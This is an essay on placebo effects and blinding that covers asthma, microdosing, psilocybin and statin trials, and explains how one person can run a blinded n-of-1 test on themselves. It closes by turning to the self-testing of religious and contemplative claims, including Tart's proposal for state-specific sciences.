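Asthma gives researchers a rare chance to compare relief with a bodily measurement that they can repeat every few minutes. The illness narrows the airways, and a machine can measure how much air a patient blows out in one second. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) tested albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, in 46 patients whose lungs had already responded to it. For comparison, the patients also used an inhaler with no drug in it, had acupuncture with a sham needle, and spent two hours in the hospital without treatment.

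Each patient was due to make 12 visits, three for each of the four conditions, in random order. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which inhaler contained the drug. The staff measured the patients' breathing every 20 minutes for two hours. The patients rated their improvement from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a percentage. They also said whether they thought the treatment was genuine. Thirty-nine patients completed the trial.

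| Condition | Average rise in air blown out in one second | How often it rose by at least 12% | Average improvement that patients reported | Patients who thought the treatment was genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 18% | 21% | not applicable |

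The drug improved the patients' breathing nearly three times as much as the placebos did. But patients rated their improvement at 50% with the real inhaler and 45% with the dummy, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A patient's belief that an inhaler was genuine favoured the real inhaler over the dummy by a likelihood ratio of only 73/66, or about 1.1. For a rise of at least 12% in measured lung function, the ratio was 77/24, or about 3.2.

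Breathing improved by about 7% after each placebo, and by just as much on visits when patients got no treatment. Without those visits, the improvement could have been mistaken for a placebo effect on the lungs. In their own ratings, however, patients reported more than twice as much improvement after a placebo as after no treatment.

Wechsler and colleagues doubt that the patients were only being polite, because untreated patients also reported some improvement. Those patients presumably expected none and had no treatment to be polite about. This argument isn't very strong. The researchers also say that the untreated patients overwhelmingly reported no improvement, so the 21% average improvement must come from a minority. And politeness could still explain the additional 24 or 25 percentage points that patients reported after a placebo.

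The ratings had other weaknesses. The researchers had devised the scale themselves, and patients couldn't use it to report feeling worse. The researchers also didn't ask how patients felt before each treatment, so patients had to judge their improvement from memory. Some may have had few symptoms at rest, and so little improvement to notice. These problems make it less surprising that the ratings didn't show the drug's effect, but people who judge a remedy at home usually have no better scale and no machine to measure the effect.

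### Four weeks of empty capsules

People who microdose take a tenth to a fifth of an ordinary dose of a psychedelic drug, such as LSD, one to three times a week. Many say it improves their mood and thinking. Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) needed a cheap way to test this in people who used their own drugs at home. For *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, they recruited people who already intended to microdose and taught them to hide from themselves what they were taking.

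Each participant put microdoses into some opaque capsules and left identical ones empty. They packed a week's capsules into each envelope with a printed code, shuffled the envelopes and drew four by a set procedure. The draw gave a third of people four weeks with microdoses, a third four weeks of empty capsules, and a third two weeks of each. A microdose week contained two microdoses, and the other capsules were empty. Participants scanned the codes, so the researchers knew what each person had taken but the person did not. Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished.

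After the four weeks, the microdosers had improved on well-being, mindfulness, life satisfaction and paranoia, as the enthusiastic stories had suggested. But people who had taken only empty capsules improved too. Paranoia scores fell by 5.0 points among the microdosers and 3.4 among those on placebo, and mindfulness scores rose by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively. Chance could explain all the differences between the two groups. A modest benefit is still possible, because well-being rose by 2.5 points more in the microdose group, plus or minus 5.6 points.

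In a microdosing study, some participants who had taken only empty capsules didn't believe this until they opened their leftover envelopes and found the unused microdoses. One had noticed more vivid colours and days of unusual focus. Another was astonished to have had what seemed like a powerful change of consciousness without the drug. They were presumably right that they had felt different, and they now knew that no drug had caused it.

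The participants also guessed, each day, what they had taken. They were right 72% of the time, compared with about 62% for someone who guessed at random but knew that three capsules in four were empty. When they guessed that they had taken a microdose, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. A microdose guess therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so their experience carried some information about the capsule. Szigeti and colleagues think most of this information came from bodily sensations and changes in perception, not from better moods. The average dose of LSD was 13 micrograms, and people began to guess better than chance at about 12. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* supports a threshold around there, since its participants recognised 20 micrograms but not 10.

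People rated their mood, energy and creativity about 5 points higher on days when they took a microdose. When the researchers compared days on which people had made the same guess about what was in the capsule, the only remaining difference was in how strongly people felt the drug. When they compared days with the same kind of capsule, people did significantly better on 21 of 22 comparisons if they had guessed that it was a microdose.

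Belief may not have caused the good days, because participants made their guesses after rating how they felt. Someone in a good mood may have inferred that she must have taken a microdose. In a later survey, 86% said they had wondered about the capsule before anyone asked. That makes it more likely that belief influenced the ratings, but a good mood may have started them wondering.

### When participants can tell what they took

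Researchers blind a trial so that people in both groups have the same hopes. If participants can guess their treatment, their hopes will differ, and a useless drug may appear to work. Suppose that believing you have taken the drug improves your score by 7.5 points, and that 70% of people in each group guess correctly. People on the drug gain an average of 0.7 × 7.5, or 5.25 points, while people on placebo gain 0.3 × 7.5, or 2.25. The drug appears to add 3 points, although its only effect was to help people guess which treatment they had received. If everyone guessed correctly, the apparent benefit would be 7.5 points.

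Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, simulated 500 trials of a drug with no effect. The simulated participants hoped for more from the drug than from the placebo, and 70% of the time they guessed correctly which one they had received. The drug appeared to have a statistically significant benefit in 78% of the trials, compared with about 5% when hope had no influence. They argue that a trial with a placebo group is not placebo-controlled unless the participants are actually blind. They report that pain and psychiatric researchers state whether blinding worked in only 2% to 7% of trials, and that it had failed in about half of those.

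Full doses of psychedelics make it very easy for people to guess whether they received the drug or a placebo. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 35 people with recurrent depression received either psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, or niacin, a vitamin that served as the placebo. To make guessing harder, the researchers accepted only people who had never taken a psychedelic. After eight days, depression scores had fallen by 7.3 points more in the psilocybin group. But when the researchers asked a year later, 16 of 17 people who had taken psilocybin and all 16 who answered in the niacin group knew which they had received.

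Before the dose, the two groups expected almost the same benefit, at 56.7 and 56.8 on a scale of 100. This doesn't solve the problem, because what matters is how much benefit people expect once they know whether they are hallucinating. Disappointment may also have affected the results, since someone who waits months for psilocybin and gets niacin has reason to feel worse. At six weeks, only one of 17 people in the niacin group had recovered from depression, compared with roughly 30% of people on placebo in trials of ordinary antidepressants, though the group was small and its members may have been harder to treat.

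Diana Orsini and Josh Rosenblat of the University of Toronto reviewed 112 randomised trials of psychedelics and related drugs. Only 33 had checked the blinding, and it had failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca (Giroday, 2026, *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers*). Concern about blinding was one reason the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress in 2024. The FDA will soon have to consider the issue again, because Compass Pathways completed its application on 9 November 2026 for approval of psilocybin for depression that has resisted other treatment (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*).

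Researchers cannot hide a psychedelic from the people who take it, so *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) compared eight trials of psychedelic therapy with 16 trials in which people knew they were taking an ordinary antidepressant. People in both sets of trials improved by about 12 points on a standard scale, with an estimated difference of 0.3 points in favour of the antidepressants. Balázs Szigeti had hoped to show that psychedelics would still do much better, according to UCSF's *Are Psychedelics Better Antidepressants?* (2026), so the result is unlikely to reflect his own wishes. But patients were not randomly assigned to one set of trials or the other, so one set may have contained people who were more likely to recover anyway.

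Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* that splitting the results by what people guessed, as the microdose researchers did, can make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose that 60 of 100 people on a drug improve, compared with 40 of 100 on placebo. The drug has obvious side effects, so everyone who takes it guesses correctly. People on placebo have no side effects, and only those who improve guess that they got the drug. Among people who believe they took the drug, 60% of those who did take it improved, compared with 100% of those on placebo. The drug therefore looks harmful in this group, even though it helped 20 people in every 100 overall.

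The example is extreme, but people do guess from their results. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a trial of another drug for depression, 26 people on placebo guessed so correctly, and 20 of them did so partly or wholly because they hadn't improved. The warning also applies to a correction proposed by Szigeti and colleagues, which re-weights people's scores so that correct guessers make up only half of the weighted sample. In the microdose data, the correction left a benefit only for energy, and reduced that benefit from 11.5 points to 6.8. If feeling energetic made people guess "microdose", some of the benefit it removed may have been a real effect of the drug.

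Loewinger and colleagues also point out that guessing which treatment was given doesn't undo randomisation. If psilocybin patients improve more than niacin patients, something about receiving psilocybin caused the difference, whether it was the drug's chemistry, the patients' hopes or their disappointment. A trial could separate the effects of the drug and hope by varying both. For example, a trusted doctor might encourage half the people in each group, and researchers could compare the drug with the placebo at the same level of hope. It is unclear whether anyone could control hope that precisely, or ethically.

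### Whether placebos change experience or reports

In the asthma trial, patients reported much more improvement after a placebo than after no treatment. The placebo may have made them feel better, or it may only have changed what they reported.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche have done the most to show that placebo effects are smaller than people thought. In a series of reviews, they collected trials that had both a placebo group and an untreated group, and their main analysis included 202 of them. According to the 2010 figures that Greenberg gives in the podcast, patients' own ratings were about 0.26 standard deviations better with a placebo than with nothing, and observers' ratings were about 0.13 better. On a 100-point pain scale, the difference was between three and six points, and patients usually need a change of about ten points to call themselves a little better. When Greenberg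 excluded trials with fewer than 100 people in a group, only three of the remaining 18 had found a significant effect.

Literal Banana, a pseudonymous writer, thinks that even this small effect is mostly politeness. Her essay denies that belief and suggestion heal anyone (Healthcare Economist's *There is no placebo effect…but we still need them!*, 2024, reprints its summary). Patients who get a pill have in effect been told that they should improve, so they may report improvement out of politeness. They also know whether they have received a pill, so the comparison cannot be blind. The difference appears mainly in patients' reports about themselves rather than in laboratory tests, as she would expect if only the reports had changed.

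Pain and nausea are experiences, so a placebo could relieve them without altering anything in a blood sample. If only experience had changed, a believer in placebos would also expect patients to report improvement that tests don't detect, so this pattern doesn't favour either side. There may be exceptions. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reviews trials and concludes that placebos affect some physical measurements, though not biochemical ones, and patients' politeness can't easily explain those physical effects.

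Small averages can also hide large effects in a few conditions. Researchers who study placebos directly, often by causing pain in a laboratory, find much larger effects than Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche did. Literal Banana doesn't trust these results. Pooled effects in this research can exceed 1.7 standard deviations, one study found an effect of more than seven standard deviations, and many of the largest results came from very few laboratories. She says an effect of four points on a ten-point pain scale would be better than heroin. She may well be right about the most extreme results, but we can't infer from them whether the smaller ones are genuine.

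Doctors give patients open-label placebos while telling them that the pills are inert. In some studies patients still report relief, and in others they don't. If relief required believing that the drug was real, these pills should never work. But Greenberg notes that someone can believe in placebos and so expect a pill to help even when they know it is inert. Literal Banana replies that volunteers in these studies are often excited to take part, and that enthusiastic people are likely to report success. Reports alone can't show which explanation is right, because a person who has been told why the pill should work has both a reason to feel better and a reason to say so.

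Evidence from the brain does not rely on what people say. Researchers have identified a pattern of brain activity that appears in response to painful heat, cold or pressure, and Literal Banana reports that placebos apparently leave it unchanged. This counts against the idea that placebos block the pain signal. But Greenberg reports that when he stood in freezing weather without a coat, there were short periods when he felt the cold as intensely as ever but no longer suffered from it. If a placebo did something similar, it might reduce a person's suffering without changing the pattern.

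The Editorial Magazine's *Placebos* says that patients who expect relief can release their own opioids, which act much as morphine does. The best test of this uses naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave it to dental patients, and those who had responded to a placebo then reported more pain. A hidden dose of naloxone should not make patients less polite, so this result suggests that the placebo had changed how much pain they felt. The study was small, and later experiments have had mixed results, but this kind of experiment can help distinguish real relief from politeness.

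The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Literal Banana accepts that people can briefly change how much a migraine hurts, and that emotions affect the body, but she doubts that an inert pill does this to any useful extent. She seems to be right about most conditions, based on ordinary trials, but the naloxone experiment makes it hard to believe that every placebo effect on pain is only a change in how people report it. Neither view supports a person's claim that a remedy's ingredients made her feel better, because both explain the improvement without them, either as pain eased by hope or as a lower rating of the same pain.

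### "If I feel better, the cause does not matter"

Someone who feels better may see no reason to care why. She wanted relief, and an hour without pain is just as pleasant whether the treatment or her own hope caused it.

She is right about that hour. If the remedy is cheap and harmless, and she only wants relief, she can reasonably keep using it without knowing how it works. Literal Banana says much the same, and adds that believing one can control an illness may be healthy when bad spells are sure to return. Greenberg worried that a podcast against placebos might deprive listeners of a real benefit.

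But the cause matters when she decides what to do next time. If her headache was going anyway, buying the pill again would be a waste of money. If it went because she expected relief, a cheaper pill might work as well. Getting the cause wrong isn't serious with paracetamol, but people spend thousands on remedies that they judge in the same way. A man who always starts an expensive course of treatment when his back is at its worst will nearly always be able to say that it helped, because pain at its worst usually eases anyway.

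A false belief about the cause can also be dangerous. The asthma patients felt almost as much better after sham acupuncture as after albuterol, but only albuterol opened their airways. Science-Based Medicine's *Asthma, placebo, and how not to kill your patients* adds that asthma involves inflammation that can do lasting damage, and a patient who goes by how she feels may leave it untreated. But Wechsler and colleagues suggest that emergency room visits and quality of life may matter more than the airflow that the machine measures. Those outcomes extend well beyond the two hours in which a patient feels relief.

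Feeling better is also not enough to justify recommending a treatment. If the woman tells her colleague to take the same tablets, she is predicting that the tablets will help somebody who may have a different kind of headache and less faith in tablets. A regulator faces the same problem on a larger scale. If psilocybin helps depressed people mainly because they expect it to, patients who take it after the publicity has faded may benefit much less than the trial volunteers did.

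Relief is weakest as evidence for a theory about how the world works. Greenberg is almost certain that some people feel something intense during reiki, in which a practitioner claims to channel energy into the client's body, but he doesn't believe the energy exists. Clients would feel the same whether the energy were real or the sensation came from the practitioner's attention and their own expectations, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. A client can be right that the session changed how she felt and still have learned almost nothing about whether the energy exists.

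## How one person can run a blinded test on themselves

The man who takes a herbal remedy when his back is at its worst can find out whether it works by running an n-of-1 trial. In a trial of this kind, one person switches several times between two treatments, or between a treatment and a dummy, usually in random order, and records the same outcome under each. (Statisticians use *n* for the number of people in a study.)

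Doctors have run such trials since the 1980s. Guyatt and colleagues ran an early one, which *Factors Associated With Trial Completion and Adherence in App-Based N-of-1 Trials* calls a landmark. They compared two treatments in a single patient with uncontrolled asthma and found that one was making the patient worse. Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues (2024), in *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials*, found 74 more from 2011 to 2023, some of them only planned. The typical trial had six periods of two weeks. Researchers blinded 57 of the 74, and in 49 the main outcome was what patients said about themselves. So these trials still depend on first-person evidence, but most collect it when the patient has no reason to hope for more from one treatment than the other.

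### Setting up the test

Suppose the herb should ease the man's pain within an hour or two and wear off overnight. He fills ten opaque capsules with the herb and ten identical ones with sugar. niplav, a blogger who tested caffeine in this way, sealed each pill in an unlabelled envelope with a slip of paper that named its contents. The man can do the same, then take one envelope of each kind, shuffle the two behind his back and number them 1 and 2. He repeats this until he has ten pairs, each in random order. He leaves the slips folded until the experiment ends. According to *Self-Blinded Caffeine RCT*, niplav needed an hour and a quarter to prepare 50 pills and spent less than three euros on materials.

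The man takes one capsule in the morning and rates his pain in the evening. He then waits for the capsule to wear off, a gap researchers call a washout period, before he takes the other one. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* recommends the design for stable, long-term conditions and for drugs that act and wear off quickly, since slow drugs make every period and every gap longer.

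Before he starts, he writes down what he will count and when he will stop. He might decide to run exactly ten pairs and pick the less painful day in each as the herb day, tossing a coin if the two days tie. If he decided after seeing the results, he could choose whichever of pain, sleep and mood happened to favour the herb.

### Nine out of ten

After ten pairs he unfolds the slips and finds that he picked the herb nine times. If the herb did nothing, each pick was a coin toss, and the ten picks could have turned out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of these have nine correct picks and one has ten, so his chance of getting at least nine right by luck was 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%.

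That isn't the probability that the herb is useless, which also depends on how he would have done with a herb that works. Suppose a working herb would lead him to the right capsule 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for nine correct picks is then

(10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2) / (10 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 27

If he had put the odds at 9 to 1 against the herb, they are now about 3 to 1 in its favour. Results close to nine are worth much less:

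| Correct picks out of ten | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 110 |
| 9 | 1.1% | 27 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.1 |

Seven correct picks out of ten is very weak evidence, though it may feel like success. Even if the herb really did let him pick the right capsule 80% of the time, he would get nine or more right in only 38% of such tests.

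### Carry-over, taste and missing days

Suppose the herb's effect lasts into the next day and he has left no gap. If he takes the herb first, both days feel much the same and he can only guess, but if he takes the sugar first, he is still right 80% of the time. Overall he is right 65% of the time, and his chance of getting nine or more right falls from 38% to 9%. Carry-over can also make a drug look better than it is. A heavy coffee drinker may feel dreadful the day after a caffeine capsule because of withdrawal, and so correctly pick the caffeine day as better, even though the caffeine only relieves a problem it caused.

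A telltale taste is worse, because it can produce a perfect score with no benefit. If the man can taste the herb through the capsule, he may expect relief on those days and rate his pain lower. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he can taste it, and that the taste would lead him to the right capsule 95% of the time. The probability of nine correct picks with a useless herb then rises from about 1% to about 4%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 27 to under 7. The blogger Dynomight tested theanine, an amino acid in tea that many people take for anxiety, and tried to hide any difference between the capsules by closing both eyes and taking a sip of coffee before swallowing them.

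Leaving out bad days similarly distorts the result. Suppose the man runs 12 pairs, gets nine right, and then drops two of his three misses because he had slept badly. He can now report nine out of ten. Someone guessing would get nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, and the likelihood ratio for all 12 pairs is only 4.4. He may have good reasons to exclude a day, but he should do it before he unfolds the slips, when he can't know which exclusions would make the herb look better.

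Suppose instead that he checks the slips as he goes along and stops when he likes the score. If he counts every pair up to that point, the likelihood ratio is still correct, and a useless herb has at most a 1 in 27 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 27. If he reports only his last ten pairs, that limit no longer holds, because anyone who guesses for long enough will eventually get nine right out of ten.

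### Statins, dummy tablets and empty bottles

Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks, but most people who start taking them later stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. But in blinded trials with more than 80,000 people, those on statins had no more symptoms than those on placebo. Someone whose legs ache on statins may still be an exception.

In the SAMSON trial, run from Imperial College London, 60 people tested their own reactions to statins (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*). All of them had abandoned statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting, and they did not intend to try again. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical dummy tablets and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order,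 and the rest of the trial staff didn't know the order. Every day the participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 in a phone app. If a month became unbearable, they could stop the tablets and wait for the next bottle. Forty-nine people completed the year.

Symptoms averaged 8.0 in months with an empty bottle, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The small difference between the tablets could easily be due to chance. Howard and colleagues attribute most of the symptoms to a nocebo effect, in which a person feels worse because she expects to. They measured it by dividing the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

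(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the symptom burden that came with statin tablets therefore also came with tablets that had no statin in them.

The researchers had planned to calculate this ratio for each person and average the results. The average was 2.2, with a margin of error from −62 to 67. The margin was so wide because some participants had about as many symptoms taking nothing as taking the statin, so calculating their ratios meant dividing by a number close to zero. On a statistician's advice, the researchers instead pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. Changing a main outcome after collecting the data is normally a bad sign, but the three averages lead to the same conclusion without any ratio.

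A more serious weakness is that participants could see when a bottle was empty, so the comparison between placebo and nothing was not blind. Some may have been readier to notice or report an ache in months when they were taking tablets. But the comparison between placebo and statin was blind, and that comparison bears on whether the drug caused the aches.

Patients and doctors often blame the statin because the symptoms fade soon after the patient stops taking it. In SAMSON, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. Quick relief was therefore, if anything, slightly more typical of the placebo, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Howard and colleagues think that people who experiment informally with stopping and restarting become confident in the wrong conclusion.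 A patient who stops when she feels worst and restarts when she feels well tends to improve after stopping and get worse after restarting, even if the statin has no effect. A fixed schedule would solve that problem, but she would also need placebo tablets to control for the nocebo effect.

### What the participants did with their results

The averages hide how much the year differed from one participant to another. In *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) describe one participant whose old symptoms never came back and another who had bad symptoms all year, whatever was in the bottle. Two others reliably got worse on tablets, but no worse on the statin than on the placebo. Patient 43 may have had a true reaction to the drug. If so, this patient would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the group average, and only a personal test could have corrected it.

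One such patient's result is hard to interpret, though. Even if the two kinds of tablet had identical effects, about one person in 70 would feel worse in all four statin months than in any of the four placebo months. Among 60 people, chance alone could well produce one such case. The obvious remedy is to repeat the test on that person.

After the year ended, a doctor and a nurse discussed each participant's results with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were back on statins and four more planned to restart, a large change for people who had given up statins for good. Ten of the 30 had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. Howard told the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine that participants could see the nocebo effect in their data as clearly as the researchers could. No comparison group had the conversation without the data, so nobody knows how many would have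 restarted after a sympathetic talk alone.

Of the 25 who did not restart, 18 gave side effects as the reason. They weren't necessarily being irrational, because an ache caused by expectation still hurts and may not go away when the person learns its cause. These participants were right that they felt worse on statin tablets, though most were probably mistaken in blaming the statin.

Francine Welty, a doctor whom MDedge quotes, objected that many patients develop symptoms more than two weeks after starting, and that SAMSON's results don't apply to them. Other trials partly answer this objection. StatinWISE, a similar series of n-of-1 trials with 200 people, used two-month periods and also found no significant difference between statin and placebo. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (2026) pooled large blinded trials, 19 of which followed 123,940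 people for a median of four and a half years. According to Epocrates' *Statin labels may overstate many side-effect risks, major meta-analysis suggests* (2026), only four of the 66 problems on the labels were clearly more common on statins, apart from diabetes and some muscle effects that doctors already knew about. So a few people do get muscle symptoms from the drug itself, and a patient who wants to know whether she is one of them still has to test herself.

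### Gwern Branwen's experiments on himself

SAMSON had a statistician, a manufacturer of dummy tablets and a grant. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, ran a similar test alone. *LSD microdosing RCT* describes how he tested, from September 2012 to March 2013, whether tiny doses of LSD improved his mood and work. He dissolved a dose in a jar of water, filled a second jar with plain water, and poured from each into its own opaque container, one of which was marked. He drank one at random, waited three days, drank the other, waited again, and only then looked for the mark. He had listed his measures in advance, including sleep, scores on memory flashcards, and daily ratings of mood and creativity.

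Mood and creativity were slightly lower after LSD, by amounts that could easily be chance. He felt better on waking, with a *p*-value of 0.011, but he had run seven tests. If the tests were independent and none measured a real effect, at least one would give a *p*-value that low about 7% of the time. For each of 20 pairs, he also recorded how confident he was about which container had held the drug. His guesses favoured some ability to tell over pure guessing by a ratio of only about 1.5.

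Before Gwern analysed the data, he asked James Fadiman, who had popularised microdosing, how he would explain a failure to find a benefit. Fadiman expected a benefit, but suggested that the measures might be too crude, that the dose might be too low, or that some of the drug might linger into the next block. Asking early was a good idea, because such explanations are more credible when they are given before the result is known. They may still be right. The nominal dose was 12.5 micrograms, and Szigeti and colleagues later found that at about 12, people began to guess better than chance whether they had taken the drug. Gwern replies that believers can always say the dose was wrong, and that a dose just below the best one should have had at least a small effect.

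In *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (van Nostrand and Branwen, 2026), Branwen recalls being convinced that a substance was working, then finding that he had taken the placebo that day. Knowing about the placebo effect did not protect him from it. Dynomight had the same experience. After a 16-month blinded test in which theanine did nothing, Dynomight ran another with coffee and a double dose, and again felt that the anxiety almost vanished on some days. But the envelopes showed that Dynomight's estimates of the chance of having taken theanine averaged 53% on theanine days, barely above the 49% on other days.

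Self-experimenters sometimes find effects. niplav's guesses beat chance for caffeine, but not for theanine. Gwern found that he slept worse if he took vitamin D in the evening and better if his screen turned redder at night, and he still acts on both results. But he found no effect in most of his tests, and by 2026 he had not run one for years.

One reason is statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Gwern calculated that he needed 19 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a large effect of LSD. For an effect half that size he would need 66, and with only 19 his chance would be 24%. If paracetamol eases 59% of the woman's headaches and a dummy 49%, as in the Cochrane trials, she would need almost 800 headaches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But those averages would also fit a drug that always works for a few people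 and works no better than a dummy for the rest. If she is one of those few, 20 or 30 headaches might be enough.

Treatments that act slowly take far longer to test. Gwern says in the interview that a month or two is enough for a treatment that works and wears off within a day, but that he would need about six months for one that takes three days to build up and then has to wash out. He thinks hardly anyone will persist that long.

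He says he stopped mainly because of problems with measurement. He kept finding no effect from things he was fairly sure had one, and he came to distrust his ratings. On his best days he would work on one project from morning to night, skip the gym and go to bed late. Judged by exercise and bedtime, those would be bad days, so a drug that gave him more of them would look harmful.

This is a real problem, but people are also tempted to raise it after a run of failures. Blondlot, too, decided that his critics' tests were unsuited to what he had found. Gwern, by contrast, gave up the LSD despite his doubts about his tests. The two results he still uses are about sleep, where he had a specific prediction and a fairly clear way to measure it. Most people want to know whether a remedy helps them get more out of life, which is much harder to score.

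### True of one person, but open to anyone's check

The man's wife can't feel his back pain, but she can read his 20 dated ratings and compare them with the slips. The test would be even better if she prepared the envelopes and kept the key herself. If he then picked the herb nine times out of ten, she would have strong evidence that he could tell the capsules apart, even if she thought he was a liar or an enthusiast, because neither would help him guess what was in an envelope. Wood ran the same kind of test when he put his hand in the path of the N-rays. She would still have to take his word that he felt less pain and had not just noticed a taste or a dry mouth.

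A result can be true of only one person and still be one that others can check. "This herb eases his back pain" may be true only of him, but another investigator could make up new envelopes next month and test him again, so the claim can meet the publicity requirement. When he says "My back ached less last Tuesday than it did on Monday," nobody else can check the claim, because only he can compare his pain on those two days, even though thousands of people could truthfully say the same about their own backs.

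A public record also doesn't make a result general. *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* says that researchers can't generalise from single n-of-1 trials unless they combine several. Gwern accepts that his test directly shows only that microdosing didn't help *him*, but he thinks it more likely that hope explains the enthusiasts' stories than that he is a rare person whom LSD doesn't help. That guess is reasonable, and the results from Szigeti and colleagues' 191 participants support it, but he couldn't have learned it from his own test.

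The test covers only one person, which can be an advantage for the person who runs it. According to *Exploring the Potential for Collaborative Use of an App-Based Platform*, a centre for evidence-based medicine in Oxford gives these trials its top grade, level 1, when the question is whether a treatment helps a particular patient. The man wants to know about his own back, and a trial on a thousand other people would give him only an average. His own result could still go out of date if he gets used to the herb or his back changes.

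### Claims that resist the test

A person can't run a blinded test on a change that happens only once. If a man's back pain disappears for good after one visit to a healer, he can't bring it back and try a sham visit. At best, he can ask how often such pain goes away by itself in other people. The same limit applies to a cold or an irreversible operation.

Other treatments, such as a run, a massage or a full dose of LSD, are impossible to disguise. A person can still toss a coin each day to decide whether to have the treatment. This rules out her choosing it on good days, but her hope that it works could still affect the result. Gwern did this with a low-level laser that he could not blind. A year of records had shown that he did better on days when he used it, but once he used a coin to decide, the benefit fell to zero. His result is convincing because hope should have made the laser look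 beneficial. If the benefit had remained, he wouldn't have known whether the laser or his hope caused it.

People often can't test slow effects on themselves. A SAMSON participant could find out within a year whether statins made her legs ache, but not whether they would prevent a heart attack, because she can't live the same decades both with and without the tablets. She has to rely on trials in other people for that. Howard and colleagues say these trials have included more than 170,000 patients and found that statins cut major vascular events by over 20%.

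Someone who wants to know whether years of meditation have changed her faces all these difficulties at once. She knows when she is meditating, the change may be slow, and if it is permanent, she can't return to her earlier state to compare.

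## Religious and contemplative claims that each person is told to test

Buddhist teachers have long told people to test meditation on themselves, though this is hard to do. A traditional formula describes the Buddha's teaching as *ehipassiko*, a Pali word meaning that it invites people to come and see. The Book of Mormon, which Joseph Smith published in 1830 and Latter-day Saints accept as scripture, makes a similar offer in its last chapter, promising that God will show the truth of the book to anyone who asks him "with a sincere heart, with real intent, having faith in Christ".

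Each invitation combines a claim about what a practice will do, which anyone can test by trying it, with a further claim about the world. Latter-day Saints who pray to know whether the Book of Mormon is true often describe the answer as a feeling of peace or warmth. A woman who prays and feels this knows that she felt it, but the feeling alone doesn't tell her whether God caused it or whether ancient prophets in the Americas wrote the book. Similarly, a Buddhist who meditates for a year and finds that insults bother her less has tested something the Buddha taught, but not his teaching that people are reborn.

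### Tart's sciences for altered states

The psychologist Charles Tart wanted to turn invitations like these into science. In *States of Consciousness and State-Specific Sciences*, Tart (1972) complained that scientists ignored what people learned in altered states, such as meditation or intoxication. About half of American college students had tried marijuana at the risk of jail, while researchers described its main effects as a slightly faster heartbeat, red eyes and some trouble with memory. Tart questioned whether anyone would take that risk for those effects.

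He also imagined a man on LSD who tells an investigator that the two of them are one. The investigator notes that the man has a confused sense of identity. Each reports what seems obvious to him, and the man on LSD thinks the investigator is the one whose mind isn't working properly.

In a state-specific science, researchers would learn to enter a state, make observations and form theories while in it, and compare their findings with those of others who had learned to reach it. Tart thought this would count as science if the researchers followed four rules. They must observe as carefully as they can, and other trained observers must be able to repeat their observations. Their theories must be logical and fit the observations, and must also predict new ones. These predictions can be about experience alone, such as that one experience will follow another under stated conditions.

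Tart didn't expect untrained people to be able to repeat the observations. He said he couldn't walk into a physics laboratory and confirm physicists' findings either, because it took four to ten years to train a scientist. In a note to the 1975 version of his proposal, which the Psychedelic Library reproduces, he recalls taking an article about quarks in *Science* for a joke.

Tart warned that in some states of consciousness people feel they are perceiving the truth directly and may lose any wish to check it. They may also imagine things so vividly that they mistake them for observations, and one person can pass an illusion to another, so that both agree on something false. He thought most religions had made this kind of mistake. Believers learn the doctrine first, and it then shapes experiences that seem to confirm it.

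Tart says in *TART answers ANDERSEN*, published by Fearless Books, that the article drew more than 100 comments, about half of them opposed. In 2017 the writer Kurt Andersen attacked it, accusing Tart of wanting to revise the scientific method for researchers who were high. Tart replied, and his article confirms, that he had kept the rule that theories need testable consequences and had only proposed doing science in more states of consciousness than the usual one.

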